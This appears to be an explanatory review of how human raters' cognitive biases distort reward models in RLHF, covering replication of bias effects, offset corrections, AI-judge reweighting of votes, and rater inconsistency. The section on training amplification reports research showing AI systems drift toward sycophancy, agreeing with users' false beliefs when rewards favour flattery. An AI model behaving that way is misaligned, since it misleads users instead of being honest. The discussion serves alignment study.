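| A's true lead | True pull towards A | Pull the developer assumes | A's estimated lead | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Wrong |
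| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Wrong |

### How far would a laboratory effect move the votes?

A developer might try to work out b from a published effect size, d, by converting d into log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share who pick A to the share who pick B, so they are 0 for an even split and about 1 when 73% pick A. The conversion multiplies d by π/√3, or about 1.81, which is the standard deviation of the random error that the logistic formula assumes.

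The framing effect in Many Labs 1 had a d of 0.60, or 1.09 in log-odds. If the two frames shift choices equally in opposite directions from an even split, 37% of people pick option A under one frame and 63% under the other.

The original study of money priming reported a d of 0.80, or 1.45 in log-odds. Suppose a rating page has banknotes in the background, and raters split evenly between an answer that defends the current economic system and one that criticizes it. A developer who believed the original study would subtract 1.45 from the log-odds of the first answer, turning the even split into 19 to 81. Since d was −0.02 in Many Labs 1, this correction would add a large bias to ratings that had none.

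Even when a bias is real, correcting for it can add error if its assumed size is wrong. Suppose a frame has moved an even split to 63%, and the developer corrects for it using the original d of 1.13. The corrected figure is 38%, which replaces an error of 13 percentage points with one of 12 in the opposite direction. A correction in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the true bias. The median effect in Many Labs 2 was a quarter of the original median. For an effect that shrank that much, correcting at the published size would leave three times as much error as not correcting. The *PNAS* findings that replicated kept about 70% of their original size, so correcting those at the published size would remove more than half of the error.

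These conversions only give a sense of scale. A laboratory d depends on how much people's answers vary in that task, and opinions about two chatbot answers may vary much more or less. Taken literally, the anchoring effect for births per day (d = 2.42) would turn an even split into 99 to 1, which is implausible for a preference comparison. A frame or background may also affect both answers equally, in which case b is zero however large d is. Raters who see a cue hundreds of times may also stop responding to it. A developer who needs a value for b has to measure it on the actual rating task.

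### Training can enlarge a small lead

The last step of training can turn a modest error in the reward model into a large change in the AI's behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the ideal case they analyze, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(strength × reward gap). The strength increases as the penalty for drifting from the AI's starting version weakens.

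In the first row of the table, the worse answer leads by 0.5. If the AI initially gave each answer half the time, training with a strength of 1 would make it give the worse answer 62% of the time, and training with a strength of 10 would make it do so 99% of the time. A mistaken correction has the same effect, so in the last row the AI would give the better answer less than 1% of the time.

The result also depends on the starting version. If it gave the worse answer 1% of the time, training would raise this to 1.6% at a strength of 1 and to 60% at a strength of 10.

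For real AI systems with many possible answers, Shapira and colleagues prove that weak training increases a behavior if answers showing it earn a higher average reward. Strong training can have a different effect because it depends more on the highest-scoring answers. It could therefore make the AI more sycophantic even when the reward model scores honest corrections higher on average, if rare flattering answers score extremely well. In their computational experiments, rewards often favored agreeing with a user's false belief, and the AI's behavior drifted in every setup they tried.

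One proposed correction subtracts from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Setting the penalty doesn't require an effect size from psychology. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so someone still has to know when the user is wrong.

### Behavior alone cannot separate values from biases

The table shows a small case of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behavior into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases.

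Any behavior fits any reward function if the observer can choose the planner freely. For example, these three accounts fit everything a person does:

- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always makes the worst possible choice.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given a reasonable programming language, all three absurd accounts are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account needs a much longer program because it has to describe human biases in detail.

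Their example is the experiment that anchored prices on people's Social Security numbers. They write that a full account of anchoring must go beyond showing that it exists and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. Later attempts to measure individual susceptibility to anchoring have mostly failed.

The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as reasonable. These can't be inferred from behavior, but many are uncontroversial. One is that raters don't want the opposite of everything they choose. Another is that an answer doesn't get better when it moves to the right side of the screen. With that second assumption, showing raters the same two answers in both positions can separate b from Δr. Suppose 79% of raters pick A when it is on the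 right and 43% when it is on the left, with β at 1. The log-odds are about 1.3 and −0.3. Their average, 0.5, is Δr, A's true lead, and half of their difference, 0.8, is b, the effect of being on the right.

No equally clean experiment exists for length, confidence or warmth, which raters may have good reason to value. Replication can show that a cue changes people's choices, and sometimes by how much, but deciding whether that change is an error requires a judgment about whether the cue should matter.

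### How accurate does a model of raters have to be?

Developers who make assumptions about bias will get some details wrong. Two theoretical papers examine how much these errors matter when an AI infers rewards from people's actions.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known rewards and various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, the illusion of control and a form of loss aversion. They then checked how well a program could recover the rewards.

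Biased behavior was often more informative than rational behavior when the program knew the bias. In one simulation, the program had to infer which of four sets of preferences a driver had from how the driver merged into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the preferences, which revealed almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake when speed mattered enough, which revealed about half of the information about the driver's preferences. In small random environments, every bias tested except loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

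Random error can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational rater always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or vastly better. In the Boltzmann-rational model, raters make more mistakes when the answers are closer in quality, so the rate of mistakes indicates the size of the gap.

Chan and colleagues found that when the program treated biased people as merely noisy, the results could be worse than if it had learned nothing and kept its initial guess. Getting the type of bias right but its strength wrong was often much better than assuming noise. This supports modeling biases that replicate, even when estimates of their size are rough. But the main comparisons tested leaving out a real bias rather than assuming one that doesn't exist, which is the danger with social priming. The people were also simulated, so the researchers knew the right type of bias from the start.

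Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the program infers. The example is contrived, because the person must deviate from the model at exactly the actions the program happened to observe.

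They also prove a more encouraging result. It requires, roughly, that raising the reward of an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. Then:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in predicted behavior

The error in predicted behavior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving this error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The constant c is larger when behavior responds more sharply to reward.

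The squared error in the offset example is close to this limit. Given the true rewards, a model without b predicts that 38% of raters will pick A, but 62% do. The divergence is 0.12 and c is about 0.235, so the squared error can be at most about 1.04. The estimated lead is 0.5 and the true lead is −0.5, so the actual squared error is 1.

In tests with simulated biases, the reward error shrank as the model of the person improved. The same happened with data from ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. But Hong and colleagues assume that a single true reward can be identified from the data, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Even a small error in the reward can also reverse the ranking of two answers close in quality.

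### Letting an AI judge decide which votes to discount

Horter and colleagues try to correct for bias without estimating b. An AI judge reads each comparison and estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The software then sets β for that comparison:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice has to be before it loses much of its influence, and k sets how sudden the drop is. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so β fell from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rose from 0.3 to 0.5, which is close to either keeping or deleting each choice.

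Letting β differ between votes on the same question can reverse which answer the reward model ranks higher, which no single β could do. If three raters pick the wrong answer and one picks the right one, the reward model will rank the right answer higher when the β on the right vote is more than three times the β on each wrong vote.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases. One has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, the conjunction fallacy and sunk costs. The other, called CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with a biased one and generated the votes themselves instead of using raters, usually with three votes for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

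The table shows how often the AI gave the correct answer on CogBias after training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Correct votes to biased votes | β fixed at 1 | β set by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1 at three to one, as the offset formula predicts.

In the first row, each question has one vote for each answer, so the votes contain no information about which is correct. The trained AI was still right 82.7% of the time, almost the same as the judge's 82.2% accuracy at spotting the more biased answer. The improvement therefore came from learning the judge's opinion of the answers, and these results don't show that the method recovered preferences that raters held underneath their biases. For each bias, the researchers also used 20 questions with known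 answers to find and reverse cases where the judge's verdicts pointed the wrong way.

Results for individual biases fit this explanation. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method improved the AI's score by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was one point or less. On the smaller dataset, the method also failed when the judge assessed only whether a question was likely to trigger a bias. The AI then scored 9.4%, compared with 54.6% when the judge assessed only the rater's chosen answer.

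A ratio of three biased votes to one correct vote is realistic for some problems, such as the original Linda experiment, where about 85% of people made the error. But the sunk-cost effect in Many Labs 1 (d = 0.27) would shift an even split to only about 62 to 38.

The experiments also don't test what happens when the suspected bias is absent, since every question had a correct answer and a biased one. If the judge labels a reasonable preference for detail as a conjunction fallacy, the method will discard a sound vote. Horter and colleagues defend overruling raters by saying they do so only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defense depends on how well each bias the judge looks for has replicated.

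### Bias, carelessness or no preference?

A rater who contradicts an earlier rating may be careless (a low β in the formula), may have responded to a change in wording (a change in b), or may have had no preference either time (a β of zero). Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Recommended treatment | Share of 44 cases |
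|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | Remove it or give it less weight | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | Fix the task or screen raters | 9% |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | Use it for training | 2% |

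The 44 cases come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. In each case, one person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The shares, including the 57% classed as empty, apply only to these inconsistent cases, not to all ratings. The researchers inferred each type from the content and the scores, so other readers might classify some cases differently.

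Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. It includes pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent, and two of these pairs show why individual inconsistency is not enough to identify a bias. One pair is about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the other is about how to find weaknesses in an app. For each pair, between 22% and 24% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. These differences nearly canceled out in the app pair, where the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so they look like random error. The reactor averages were 79.6 and 64.7, which looks like systematic error, although those prompts may not be quite equivalent, since only one of them mentions ignoring alarms.

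The finding that inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm relies on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random groups of prompts rated by the same person. They split raters at the median of this measure and repeatedly drew panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the dataset has 150 prompts, these 28 changes together match the 18.6%, and removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

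The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

One weakness of the measure is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who scores a question about the risks of self-injury differently from a request for methods will look less consistent than one who gives both the same score. Filtering by this measure could remove some of the most discerning raters.

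The lower ratings from inconsistent people don't prove that they are lenient, either, because careless answers also pull averages towards the middle of the scale. If a prompt deserves an 80 and a rater answers at random a quarter of the time, their ratings will average 72.5. Harmless prompts can help distinguish the two, because careless raters should score them higher than consistent raters do, while lenient raters should score them the same or lower.

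Even random error can do more damage than the simple formula suggests. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of comparisons. Swapping 10% reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine check would probably miss the errors. But the smaller model's average reward gap between winning and losing answers halved once about 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. The damage also depended on which pairs were swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs closest in reward nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping the 30% furthest apart left most of it intact.

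With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which answers were better, yet the scores were not random. Their correlation with answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. When Wu used such a model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, its picks were no better than random ones, although their scores kept rising as the number of answers grew.
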